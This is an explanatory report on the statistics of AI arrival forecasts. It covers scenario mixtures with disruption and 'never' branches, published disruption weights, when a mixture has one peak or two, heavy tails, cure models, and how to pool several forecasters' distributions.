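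Some candidates for a missing idea now look weaker. In 2025 many people in the industry thought that useful AI agents would require a major change in design, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Wiblin saw no progress on those supposed obstacles, yet agents became useful late that year, apparently through more data, compute and reinforcement learning. He also listed original insight as an ability that current models might lack. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

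Uncertainty about how well AI will handle untidy practical work is a better reason to keep a stagnation branch. Companies train models most effectively on tasks that a computer can check, and nobody knows how far the gains carry over to other tasks. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm with an AI manager, which hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband. But it sometimes failed to order the day's food, and it bought 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Researchers have no measure of whether the gap between AI performance on tidy and untidy work is narrowing.

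This kind of stagnation could delay company-running AI by a decade but hardly affect the Automated Coder, so a forecaster can't apply a stagnation weight from an AGI forecast to a forecast of automated coding. Wiblin moved his AGI arrival estimate about one year earlier in the first half of 2026, but he still sees a real chance that the transition will last until the mid-2030s.

### Weights for war, regulation and other shocks

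Published weights for disruption are rare. One set comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. Their milestone is AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They divided the route to it into ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

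| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
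| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

An event counts as derailing progress only if it delays the milestone past 2043. The estimate for war multiplies a 40 percent chance of a severe war by a 75 percent chance that such a war would cause that much delay. This gives a 30 percent chance that war derails progress, leaving a 70 percent chance that it does not.

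The chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 38 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore thought that outside shocks had a 62 percent chance of pushing the milestone past 2043 in a world otherwise on course for it. This disruption weight is large but has little effect on their conclusion. The ten steps multiply to 0.4 percent, and removing the five shocks would raise that to only about 1 percent. The running-cost step, at 16 percent, lowers the result more than all the shocks combined. If the first three steps were certain, the result would be about 10 percent, even with all five shocks included.

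### The objection to multiplying many steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that almost any product of ten probabilities will be low, and readers raised this as an objection. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five bell-curve quantities will be above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. This gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct one half, because it ignores cases in which a high value makes up for a low one. Similarly, in AI development, an efficient algorithm needs fewer chips, and a clever AI can work with a clumsier robot.

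Another reader objected that the steps are correlated, so success in one makes success in others more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the steps are "massively correlated" but said their estimates already account for this. Their 46 percent estimate for chips and power, for example, assumes that AI has already become capable and cheap, and would have been much lower without that assumption.

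That answers the point about correlation but only part of Christiano's objection. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even when the steps are correlated, but the product leaves out every future in which the milestone arrives even though one of the steps failed. Sanders replied that they had averaged over a wide range of possible compute needs, which allows for some compensation between algorithms and hardware. He thought the main disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself. If AI automates research, the later steps could follow quickly from the earlier ones, and the separate estimates for those later steps would be too low.

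Christiano also asked what event the 70 percent for war described, since a war would make AGI harder to build but not impossible. He took the number to be the factor by which thinking about war lowers the estimate, and wondered why the list had no similar factors for events that would speed AI up. The number has a clearer meaning in a mixture, where it is the weight of the futures in which no war pushes the milestone past 2043, and the other 30 percent goes to a branch with its own, later dates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not need those dates because they asked only about 2043, but a forecaster who wants a whole distribution has to supply them.

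Another objection concerns timing. If the first five steps have only a 1 percent chance of success by 2043, then in the rare futures where they succeed, they probably do so just before the deadline. That leaves very little time for anything to go wrong, as a reader quoted by Sanders argued. Sanders drew the opposite conclusion, because even a short delay would push a milestone due in 2042 past 2043. His argument is better if a shock, such as a war over Taiwan, can strike at any time before the milestone. But the first five estimates must then be for a world without shocks. If they already allow for a war that slows chip production, applying the 70 percent counts that war twice.

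Some of the capability estimates have become outdated since 2023, especially the one for running costs. Wiblin reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed the software tasks that METR uses to test models and found that AI's cost has stayed at around 3 percent of a human's, even as the tasks have grown longer. For an hour's work by an engineer who costs $200 an hour, that would be $6. The figure applies only to tasks that AI can complete, so it doesn't show that AI can replace a whole worker at that price, but there is now much less reason to fear that capable AI would be too expensive to use for computer work.

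Faster progress in algorithms is part of the reason. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quoted a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra and others had assumed algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, when the actual rate was 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms would improve by a factor of about 4 at the first rate and about 240 at the second.

The argument about the second step has also weakened for digital work. Sanders expected slow feedback from the real world to hold AI back, as it had held back self-driving cars. Software developers avoided much of that problem by training models on huge numbers of tasks that a computer can grade. His concern still applies to jobs such as running a company, where results take months to appear. Robots also have further to go. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid packed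 car parts with 96 percent success, but this was a proof of concept on one kind of task. These developments have little effect on the chance of a war or a depression, so a forecaster can reject the 0.4 percent estimate and still use the last five rows as a starting point.

### Adjusting a weight to the length of the forecast

Those rows cover the 20 years from 2023 to 2043, so a forecast with a median of five years needs a smaller weight. The usual conversion uses the hazard, the chance that an event happens in the next short period if it has not happened yet. If the hazard is constant at h per year, the chance of avoiding the event for t years is e^(−ht). Setting e^(−20h) equal to 0.38 gives a hazard of about 4.9 percent a year.

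| Length of forecast | Chance of a derailing shock |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 9% |
| 5 years | 22% |
| 10 years | 39% |
| 20 years | 62% |

Dividing 62 percent by four would give 15.5 percent for five years, which is too low. Over 20 years, some shocks strike futures that an earlier shock has already derailed, so they add nothing to the total. A smaller share of shocks overlap in this way over five years.

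A shock must also come before the milestone, whose date is uncertain. In the invented baseline branch, a war has much less time to occur if the milestone arrives after two years than if it arrives after 15. Averaging the chance of a shock over all the baseline dates gives about 23 percent, close to the example's 25 percent weight for disruption.

The conversion is also rough because what counts as derailment depends on the deadline. A two-year delay matters if the milestone was due in 2042 but not if it was due in 2035. Two years is a large delay for any five-year forecast, so its disruption branch should include some shocks that the original estimate ignores, which would push the weight above 22 percent. But a shock in the last months before a milestone may come too late to matter.

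The hazard is also unlikely to stay constant. Governments have more reason to intervene as AI becomes more powerful, so the chance of strict regulation may be low this year and much higher in the year before the milestone. A forecaster who expects this can set a separate hazard for each year and add them up. For example, invented annual hazards of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percent sum to 26 percent, which makes the chance of at least one shock 1 − e^(−0.26), or about 23 percent.

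A reader should add back only the shocks that a published forecast excludes. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, for example, excludes deliberate slowdowns but not wars. On the figures above, regulation alone has a 30 percent chance of derailing progress over 20 years, or about 9 percent over five. If the group's dates already allow for wars, pandemics and depressions, using the full 22 percent would count them twice.

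### Shared causes and double counting

The five shocks are not independent. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips and cause a depression, and a serious AI accident could lead to strict regulation. A forecaster who treats the chances of derailment as unconditional probabilities and adds them gets 30 + 10 + 30 + 10 + 5, or 85 percent, which is correct only if no two shocks ever occur together. If regulation and war always occurred together, and the three smaller risks occurred only alongside them, the total would be 30 percent. The individual probabilities don't determine where between 30 and 85 percent the total lies.

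Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 62 percent because each of their estimates assumes that progress has survived the earlier items on the list. Their 5 percent for depressions therefore applies only if no war, pandemic or regulation has already derailed AI. Someone who uses it as the total risk from depressions will probably set that risk too low. For most purposes, one disruption branch with a combined weight is safer than five small branches. A forecaster needs separate branches only when the delays differ a great deal, as they might between a two-year moratorium and a war that destroys most chip factories.

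Shocks and technical progress can also have common causes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a world on the way to transformative AGI has a higher risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics than a world where AI stalls. Their 62 percent describes that faster world, so applying it to a stagnation branch would overstate the danger. One commentator accepted a 30 percent chance of derailment from war while chip production remains concentrated in Taiwan. But the fifth step, a massive expansion of production, might well spread factories across more countries, and a war in one place would then do less damage. A recession can also move a future from one branch to another, because it may end the growth in AI spending several years before chips run short. Given the order of the sorting questions, that future counts as a disruption because an outside event caused the delay.

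The baseline trend may already include the effects of some shocks. Suppose AI gains one point of progress in a normal year and none in a year with a serious shock, and one year in ten has such a shock. The long-run trend is then 0.9 points a year, so a forecaster would expect to reach a milestone nine points away in ten years, including one year lost to a shock. A forecaster who slows the trend by another tenth to allow for shocks counts them twice and gets a little over 11 years.

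A forecaster can avoid this either by measuring progress in undisturbed years only and putting every shock in the disruption branch, or by keeping the observed trend and including only shocks worse than those in the record. The second is usually easier, because few AI trends are long enough to separate undisturbed years from disrupted ones. The compute used to train leading models kept growing quickly through the pandemic that began in 2020, so a forecaster who extends that trend should count only pandemics considerably worse than COVID-19 in the disruption branch. The record includes no war between great powers, so the forecaster should add the full weight of that risk.

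## Combining the branches into one distribution

Once a forecaster has chosen the branches and their weights, the rest of the forecast is arithmetic, but the results can be surprising. Two distinct scenarios can produce a combined curve with only one peak, and even a tiny chance that the milestone never arrives makes the average arrival time infinite.

### Mean and variance

The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the branch means. The never branch in the invented example has no mean, so the calculation can cover only the two branches in which the milestone arrives. Their weights total 0.90, and dividing by that total gives the baseline branch a weight of 0.722 and the disruption branch 0.278. The mean of a lognormal is m × e^(s²/2), which is 5.67 years for the baseline and 21.67 for the disruption. The mean given arrival is therefore 0.722 × 5.67 + 0.278 × 21.67, or about 10.1 years.

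The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and in a mixture it has two parts:

Var(T) = Σ w_i σ_i² + Σ w_i (μ_i − μ)²

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of branch i, and μ is the mean of the mixture. The first sum is the average spread within the branches, and the second is the spread between their means. The standard deviation is 3.0 years for the baseline branch and 9.0 years for the disruption branch.

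| Source of variance (invented example, given arrival) | Years squared | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within the baseline branch | 6.6 | 8% |
| Spread within the disruption branch | 22.6 | 28% |
| Spread between the two branch means | 51.4 | 64% |
| Total | 80.6 | 100% |

The standard deviation of the combined distribution is the square root of 80.6, or about 9.0 years. Learning the exact baseline date would reduce it only to 8.6 years, while learning which branch lies ahead would remove 64 percent of the variance on average. So a better model of undisrupted progress does little to narrow this forecast, although variance gives late dates a lot of influence because it squares distances from the mean. The spread within the baseline matters more to someone who cares only about the next five years.

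### When two branches produce two peaks

The simplest case is an equal mixture of two normal curves with the same standard deviation. A normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its centre and upward beyond that. By symmetry, the mixture is level midway between the two centres, so it has either a peak or a valley there. If the centres are more than two standard deviations apart, the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upward there and form a valley with a peak on either side. If the centres are closer together, both curves bend downward at the midpoint and merge into a single peak. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) proves this by showing that, with centres at −a and a and a standard deviation of 1, the second derivative at the midpoint is proportional to a² − 1, which is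 positive when a is greater than 1.

With unequal weights, the smaller curve can disappear into the slope of the larger one. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, give an exact condition: the centres must be more than two standard deviations apart, and the weight must lie within a middle interval that widens as they separate. Their formula gives these thresholds:

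| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Smaller weight needed for two peaks |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | Impossible at any weight |
| 2.5 | More than 38% |
| 3 | More than 19% |
| 4 | More than 1.3% |

*Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) gives a quicker check. If the centres are d standard deviations apart, there are certainly two peaks when the smaller weight multiplied by e^(d²/8) is at least 1. This condition is stricter than necessary. At three standard deviations, for example, it requires the smaller weight to be at least about a third.

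The required distance also changes if the curves have different widths. When one is twice as wide as the other, Ray and Lindsay's condition requires the centres to be more than about 2.4 of the narrower curve's standard deviations apart, and again only some weights give two peaks. According to *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017), a mixture of k normal curves over a single quantity such as time has at most k peaks. A forecast with one normal curve for each of the baseline, disruption and stagnation branches can therefore have at most three peaks, and will often have fewer.

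Waiting times usually have skewed distributions, which need their own tests. *A multifactor regime-switching model for inter-trade durations in the limit order market* (2019) derives a test for the inverse Gaussian distribution, which it uses to model the time between trades on a financial market. The details differ, but the weight must again lie within an interval.

### One peak and a shoulder in the invented example

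The mixture has only one peak, even though the medians of its two invented branches are 15 years apart. The table gives the mixture's density in percent per year, along with the density when the disruption branch's log-spread is reduced from 0.4 to 0.2.

| Years from now | Log-spread 0.4 | Log-spread 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 13 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
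| 19 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

When the disruption branch has a log-spread of 0.4, the mixture's density peaks just before year 4 and falls from then on. It drops by three-quarters between years 5 and 10 but by only about a sixth between years 13 and 18, forming a shoulder where the rising disruption branch nearly offsets the falling baseline. With a log-spread of 0.2, about 68 percent of the disruption branch lies between years 16.4 and 24.4, and the density has a second peak near year 19, after a valley near year 13. The mixture's median is about 7.2 years in both versions, because very little of the disruption branch's probability falls before then.

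The number of peaks also depends on the scale of the time axis, even though the probability of any range of dates stays the same. On a logarithmic time axis, both branches are normal curves, and the original example has two peaks, near years 5 and 19, with a dip between years 12 and 13. Changing to ordinary years divides the density at time t by t, because a late year takes up less of a logarithmic axis than an early one. This lowers the late peak almost four times as much as the early one, so the late peak becomes a shoulder.

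Ray and Lindsay's test confirms this. Dividing by t leaves each branch a normal curve in ln t, but moves its centre to the branch's mode (year 3.9 or 17.0) and multiplies its weight by e^(s²/2)/m. The disruption branch's share of the combined weight falls from 28 percent to about 8 percent, which is below the slightly more than 12 percent needed for a second peak.

Small changes in the inputs can give the combined distribution a second peak. This happens if the log-spread of the disruption branch falls from 0.40 to 0.35, which narrows its 68 percent range only from 13.4–29.8 years to 14.1–28.4 years. It also happens if the disruption branch's weight rises from 25 to about 34 percent and the baseline's weight falls by the same amount. Nobody can estimate the length of a hypothetical war or moratorium that precisely, so a forecaster should not draw strong conclusions from whether the curve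 has one peak or two.

A single peak doesn't show that the forecaster had a single scenario in mind. Ray and Lindsay point out that a one-peaked curve that fits a mixture of two normal groups also fits a single group that is not normally distributed, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Most of the forecasts in Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* have an early peak and a long slope to the right, and Ord thinks everyone's should look roughly like that. His own forecast for transformative AI, made in March 2026, has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. A lognormal spreads by the same factor on both sides of its median, so one with a median of 12 years and a 10th percentile of 3 would have its 90th percentile at 48 years. Ord's 90th percentile is about twice that. A slow branch could produce the longer tail, though the essay does not divide his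 forecast into branches.

### Why the hazard of a mixture falls

The hazard at time t is the density divided by the probability that the milestone has not arrived yet, or f(t)/(1 − F(t)). The hazard of the mixture falls over time even when every branch has a constant hazard, as in a hypothetical case where two equally weighted branches have hazards of 20 percent and 2 percent a year.

| Years without arrival | Chance of being in the fast branch | Hazard of the mixture, per year |
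|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 29% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 14% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 3% | 2.5% |

Each branch's hazard stays constant, but the mixture's hazard falls toward that of the slower branch for as long as both branches remain possible. The milestone tends to arrive early in fast futures, so slow futures make up a growing share of those in which it has not yet arrived. The mixture's hazard is the average hazard across these remaining futures, and it falls at a rate equal to the variance of their hazards.

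Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, uses this result to explain why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last much longer. Uncertainty about a constant hazard is enough to produce this effect, because each uneventful year is evidence that the hazard was low all along. Such things need not become sturdier with age, though people often assume they do. Ord's example is a radioactive atom of an unknown type. The atom does not change, but the observer has more and more reason to expect it to last. Similarly, a falling hazard in an AI forecast does not imply that research is getting harder.

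When the branches' own hazards change over time, the hazard of the whole mixture can rise and fall more than once. In the main invented example, the hazard has two peaks, although the density has only one. The hazard rises to about 15 percent a year between years 4 and 5, falls to about 5.2 percent near year 13, and rises again to about 5.7 percent around year 19. It then falls towards zero as the never branch makes up a growing share of the remaining probability.

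Some of the decline comes from the lognormal itself. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a study of how long facts in linked databases stay current, notes that a lognormal hazard rises to a peak and then decreases. Lognormal curves fitted the study's data better than Weibull curves, a standard family for lifetimes. The paper's explanation is that Weibull curves with different timescales add up to something close to a lognormal. A forecaster who uses a single lognormal for the baseline may therefore already be averaging over faster and slower kinds of progress.

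### Long tails and heavy tails

A tail can look long without being heavy in the strict sense. Statisticians call a tail heavy if the chance of still waiting eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the wait is exponential within each of two branches, with a mean of 5 years in a branch with 90 percent weight and 50 years in a branch with 10 percent. The chance of waiting more than a century is about 1.4 percent, some 500 times higher than for a single exponential with the same overall mean of 9.5 years. But once the fast branch contributes almost nothing, the remaining chance halves about every 35 years, so the tail is still exponential.

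A mixture with a finite number of branches has the tail of the branch with the heaviest tail. Far enough out, the other branches contribute almost nothing, and the chance that arrival has not yet happened is close to that branch's weight multiplied by its own chance of no arrival yet. Changing the weight changes the height of the tail but not how quickly it falls. In the main invented example, arrival after year 25 has a probability of about 7 percent, and the disruption branch accounts for more than 99 percent of that. This tail is heavy in the strict sense only because lognormal tails are. Both branches have finite means and variances, so the mixture conditional on arrival does too.

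Mixing can create a heavy tail even when none of the component distributions has one, but only with a continuous range of possible rates. Suppose the wait is exponential with an unknown rate λ, and the forecaster describes uncertainty about λ with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. Its density is g(λ) = β^k λ^(k−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(k), where k sets the shape, β is a number of years, and dividing by Γ(k) makes the total probability one.

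1. If the rate were known, the chance of still waiting at time t would be e^(−λt).
2. Averaging over the possible rates gives P(T > t) = ∫ e^(−λt) g(λ) dλ = (β^k / Γ(k)) ∫ λ^(k−1) e^(−(β+t)λ) dλ, with both integrals running from zero to infinity.
3. The last integral equals Γ(k) / (β+t)^k, so P(T > t) = (β / (β+t))^k = (1 + t/β)^(−k).

This is the Lomax distribution. Its tail falls as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential. The mean is the area under this curve, which is β/(k−1) when k is greater than 1. When k is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, because the average wait at a known rate is 1/λ and rates close to zero are likely enough to make the average of 1/λ infinite. The variance is infinite when k is 2 or less.

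Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive the same formula as a forecasting tool, with the observation period as β and the number of events as k. They apply it to earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, the last three of which came in 2010, 2014 and 2015. The observation period starts at the 2010 earthquake, and they round it to 12 years. That earthquake isn't counted as an event, so k = 2.

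| | Rate known to be 1 in 6 years | Rate uncertain (k = 2, β = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no earthquake for 7.5 years | 29% | 38% |
| Chance of no earthquake for 50 years | 0.02% | 3.7% |
| Average wait | 6 years | 12 years |

The average rate is the same in both columns, so uncertainty about the rate accounts for the whole difference. If a forecaster knew only that the last earthquake happened seven years ago, k would be 1, the median wait would be seven years, and the mean wait would be infinite.

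When the event has never happened, Sevilla and Erdil recommend using k = 1. AI research began in 1956, and 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020, so the formula gives a chance of 1 − (1 + 16/64)^(−1), or 20 percent, for AGI by 2036. Davidson's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, reached the same figure with Laplace's original rule, but Davidson rejected it because the rule implies a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of research. Using a first-year chance of 1 in 300 instead, he got 4 percent by 2036. His method is the discrete counterpart of the Lomax calculation. It mixes over an unknown chance of success per year, so the chance for the next year falls with each failure, from 1 in 300 at the start to 1 in 364 after 64 failures.

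Davidson also counted research effort and computing power instead of years, and his central estimate rose to 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. He deliberately left out how close AI seemed to the goal. That was a reasonable starting point in 2021 but is a poor guide now that there is so much direct evidence. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their rule can overestimate the chance of early success when there are good prior reasons to expect a long wait.

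The tail is heavy only if the hazard rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. Ord shows that if a forecaster is certain the hazard rate is above some minimum, even a very low one, the tail eventually becomes exponential. The tail stays heavy when the hazard rate grows as a power of time, provided its scale is uncertain and could be very low, but not when the hazard rate grows exponentially.

A disagreement in *What's a good probability distribution family* depends on that last condition. One contributor assumed that the chance of AGI rises in proportion to available computing power, which grows exponentially, so the cumulative chance would reach 99 percent very soon after reaching 50 percent. Another replied that the growth rate is uncertain and that a wide mixture over possible rates would leave much more probability for late dates. Ord's result supports the first contributor only while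 exponential growth continues, which is unlikely to be more than a few years because chips and money are limited. A stagnation branch is therefore likely to affect the late tail more than the exact shape of the baseline does.

### What a never branch does to the mean and percentiles

A never branch has an even stronger effect on the mean than a heavy tail. *A support vector machine-based cure rate model for interval censored data* writes a waiting time of this kind as

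T = J T* + (1 − J) ∞

where J is 1 if the event will eventually happen and 0 if it won't, and T* is the waiting time when it does. Any positive probability that J is 0, even one in a billion, makes the mean of T infinite. An infinite mean therefore says almost nothing about how long the wait is likely to be.

A never branch also leaves the upper percentiles without dates. In the main invented example, that branch has a weight of 10 percent, so the cumulative curve levels off at 90 percent. The 80th percentile is about 22 years and the 89th about 40 years, but the 90th and all higher percentiles have no date. A never weight of 50 percent or more would remove the median too. Davidson gave an initial weight of 10 percent to AGI being impossible in his central case and 20 percent in his most sceptical one. A 10 percent weight is far too small to remove a median by itself, and his forecast had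 no median before 2100 mainly because he thought success would be slow.

Medical statisticians have used the same structure for about 75 years, according to *Incorporating the possibility of cure into network meta-analyses*, which credits Boag and Berkson and Gage with introducing it. Their "cure models" assume that some patients will never have the event under study, such as a relapse. If π is the proportion cured, the chance of having had no event by time t is

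S(t) = π + (1 − π) S_u(t)

where S_u is the curve for uncured patients. With π = 0.10, this is the invented forecast turned upside down. The event need not be a medical setback: *Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing* applies the model to the age at which children receive an autism diagnosis, which most children never do.

Researchers usually estimate π from the height at which the survival curve levels off. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) show that this estimate can be badly wrong. They simulated 5,000 patients whose hazard rose and fell in waves and who would all eventually have the event, so the true cured fraction was zero. With two to three time units of follow-up, the curve levelled off, standard tests indicated a cured group, and the model put it at about 55 percent. With six to seven units, the tests still indicated a cured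 group, and the estimate was 25 percent.

AI forecasters can't estimate the weight on "never" from observed frequencies, because a milestone arrives for the first time only once and there is no population of similar worlds to follow. The weight is therefore a judgement. A flat stretch late in a forecaster's cumulative curve reflects that judgement and is not separate evidence for it.

Putter and Andersen also object that the term "cured" hides what happens to people instead of the event being studied. Of 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. In a cure model, patients over 30 appeared slightly more likely to be cured (87 percent against 84), although the difference was not statistically significant. But the older patients were much more likely to die in remission, which prevented them from relapsing. Putter and Andersen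 recommend modelling such competing events directly.

A forecaster can do the same by asking what could prevent the milestone, such as a permanent ban or the collapse of industrial civilisation. Suppose such an event has a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year, also an invented number. It would come before the milestone in about 3 percent of futures on the baseline schedule and about 10 percent on the disruption schedule, because the longer delay gives it more time to happen. A forecaster who makes the disruptions longer should therefore also raise the weight on "never", unless that weight represents only doubt that the milestone is possible.

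## Pooling several forecasters or models

Statisticians call a mixture of several people's or models' forecasts a linear pool. Its probability of arrival by a given date is the weighted average of the individual forecasts' probabilities for that date.

Two peaks in one person's forecast mean that person thinks AI development could go either way. A pool of two people's forecasts can have two peaks because they disagree, even if each expects only one. If one persuaded the other, a peak would disappear although nothing about AI development had changed. A reader therefore can't treat a two-peaked pool as evidence that AI development could go either way without looking at the individual curves.

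### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

In an invented example, two forecasters are pooled with equal weights. Both use lognormal distributions with a log-spread of 0.4, but the early forecaster's median is 4 years from now and the late forecaster's is 30. The pool's median is about 11 years, close to the point of lowest probability density between its two peaks. Each forecaster gives only about 4 percent probability to the period between years 8 and 15, and so does the pool. The forecasters therefore agree that the milestone is unlikely to arrive near the pool's median.

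The main alternative is to average dates instead of probabilities. For each probability u, the reader finds the date by which each forecaster gives that chance of arrival, written Q_i(u), and averages those dates:

Q(u) = Σ w_i Q_i(u)

This method is called quantile averaging. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes it as averaging the cumulative curves horizontally, whereas the linear pool averages them vertically. In the invented case, the two dates are 4e^(0.4z) and 30e^(0.4z), where z is the standard normal value for the chosen probability (0 for 50 percent, 1.28 for 90 percent). Their average is 17e^(0.4z), so the combined distribution is also lognormal, with a median of 17 years and the same log-spread of 0.4.

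| Invented pair of forecasters | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks, in years from now | 3 and 26 | 14 |
| Median | 11 years | 17 years |
| Mean | 18.4 years | 18.4 years |
| Standard deviation | 17.1 years | 7.7 years |
| 80 percent interval | 2.9 to 42 years | 10.2 to 28.4 years |
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 36% | 0.1% |
| Chance of arrival between years 8 and 15 | 4% | 35% |

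Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that simple averages of probabilities and of quantiles always have the same mean, but that the quantile average has the lower variance. In this example, a government that relied on the quantile average would treat arrival within five years as practically impossible, although one of its two advisers thinks it 71 percent likely.

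Another drawback of quantile averaging for AI forecasts is that the result depends on the scale of the time axis. Averaging the logarithms of the waiting times instead of the times themselves lowers the median from 17 years to 11. The linear pool is the same on either scale.

Quantile averaging also handles "never" badly, because a single sceptic can make the whole group's upper percentiles infinite. If one of ten equally weighted forecasters gives a 40 percent chance that the milestone never arrives and the other nine give none, the linear pool has a 4 percent chance of "never". Quantile averaging gives 40 percent, because the sceptic's date is infinite at every percentile above the 60th, which makes the average of the ten dates infinite too.

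### Which average is better calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. Pooling well-calibrated forecasts usually gives a forecast that is not confident enough. Suppose a milestone has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035, and two forecasters each see an independent clue that points the right way 80 percent of the time. If both clues are favourable, each forecaster gives 80 percent, and so does the pool. The correct figure is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent, because two independent favourable clues are stronger evidence than one.

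Ranjan and Gneiting proved this result for yes-or-no events in 2010, and Krüger (2024) proves a general version in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*. If every forecaster's actual error matches, on average, the error implied by the spread of their forecast, the pool's actual error is smaller than its spread implies, by twice the average disagreement. Quantile averaging reduces this underconfidence but doesn't remove it. Krüger also shows that averaging well-calibrated distributions by either method generally produces a distribution that fails a strict test of calibration.

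Studies of real forecasts disagree on which method is better. Lichtendahl and colleagues used forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American poll. They found that the quantile average beat the linear pool whether the pool was underconfident or overconfident. According to *Forecast combinations*, Busetti found in 2017 that quantile averaging also did better when the individual distributions had large biases.

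*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) found the opposite in 49 studies of expert judgement. The quantile average failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5 percent level in 28 of them, while the equal-weight pool failed in only 2. Even a perfectly accurate method would fail in two or three of the 49 by chance. The quantile averages were narrower, and so more informative, but too often they were concentrated around the wrong answer.

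The two sets of results may differ because the forecasters erred in different ways. Krüger's theorem applies to forecasters whose stated ranges are about right, and pooling their forecasts gives a range that is too wide. When forecasters' ranges are too narrow, the extra width from pooling is a useful correction.

The choice of pooling method also depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* points out that the linear pool keeps the variation between models, while quantile averaging cancels it as though it were sampling error. Canceling it is reasonable when analysts measure the same trend and get slightly different slopes, but much less so when one forecaster thinks present methods will lead to AGI and another thinks a decisive idea is missing, because neither view implies a date halfway between theirs. Most large disagreements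 about AI timelines are of the second kind, so the linear pool is usually the safer choice.

*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at each date. The median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. But if three forecasters' curves never cross, the result is the middle forecaster's curve, no matter how far away the other two are.

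A linear pool never does worse than its members do on average, whatever the forecasters' faults. Suppose two people give a milestone a 90 percent and a 30 percent chance of arriving by some date. If it arrives, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, while the pooled forecast of 60 percent has a squared error of 0.16. If it doesn't arrive, the average is 0.45 and the pool's error is 0.36. The pool's error is 0.09 lower either way. Krüger proves that this advantage over the average member always equals the disagreement among the forecasters, for whole distributions as well as single probabilities. The best member may still beat the pool, but nobody knows in advance who that is.

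By the same mathematics, if all the forecasters are expected to do equally well, the best fixed weights maximize the expected disagreement within the pool. Equal weights are best if every pair also disagrees equally. If two of three forecasters rely on the same model and always give the same answer, those two should share half the weight and the third should get the other half.

### How the survey of AI researchers combines its answers

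The large survey by Grace and colleagues uses a linear pool. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's pairs, then averaged the cumulative curves with equal weights. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence combines 1,714 curves and has a median of 2047.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't fit three points exactly. It also has a single peak, so it can't represent a respondent who has two scenarios in mind, and its cumulative probability always rises to 100 percent, so it can't represent one who thinks the milestone may never arrive.

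The report's main invented example, with its baseline, disruption and never branches, shows how large the error can be. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone who believed the mixture would answer about 61, 77 and 90 percent. A gamma curve can match all three answers to within three percentage points, but it then gives about a 33 percent chance of arrival within two years, while the mixture gives 2 percent. It also gives about 98 percent within a century, while the mixture has levelled off at 90 percent.

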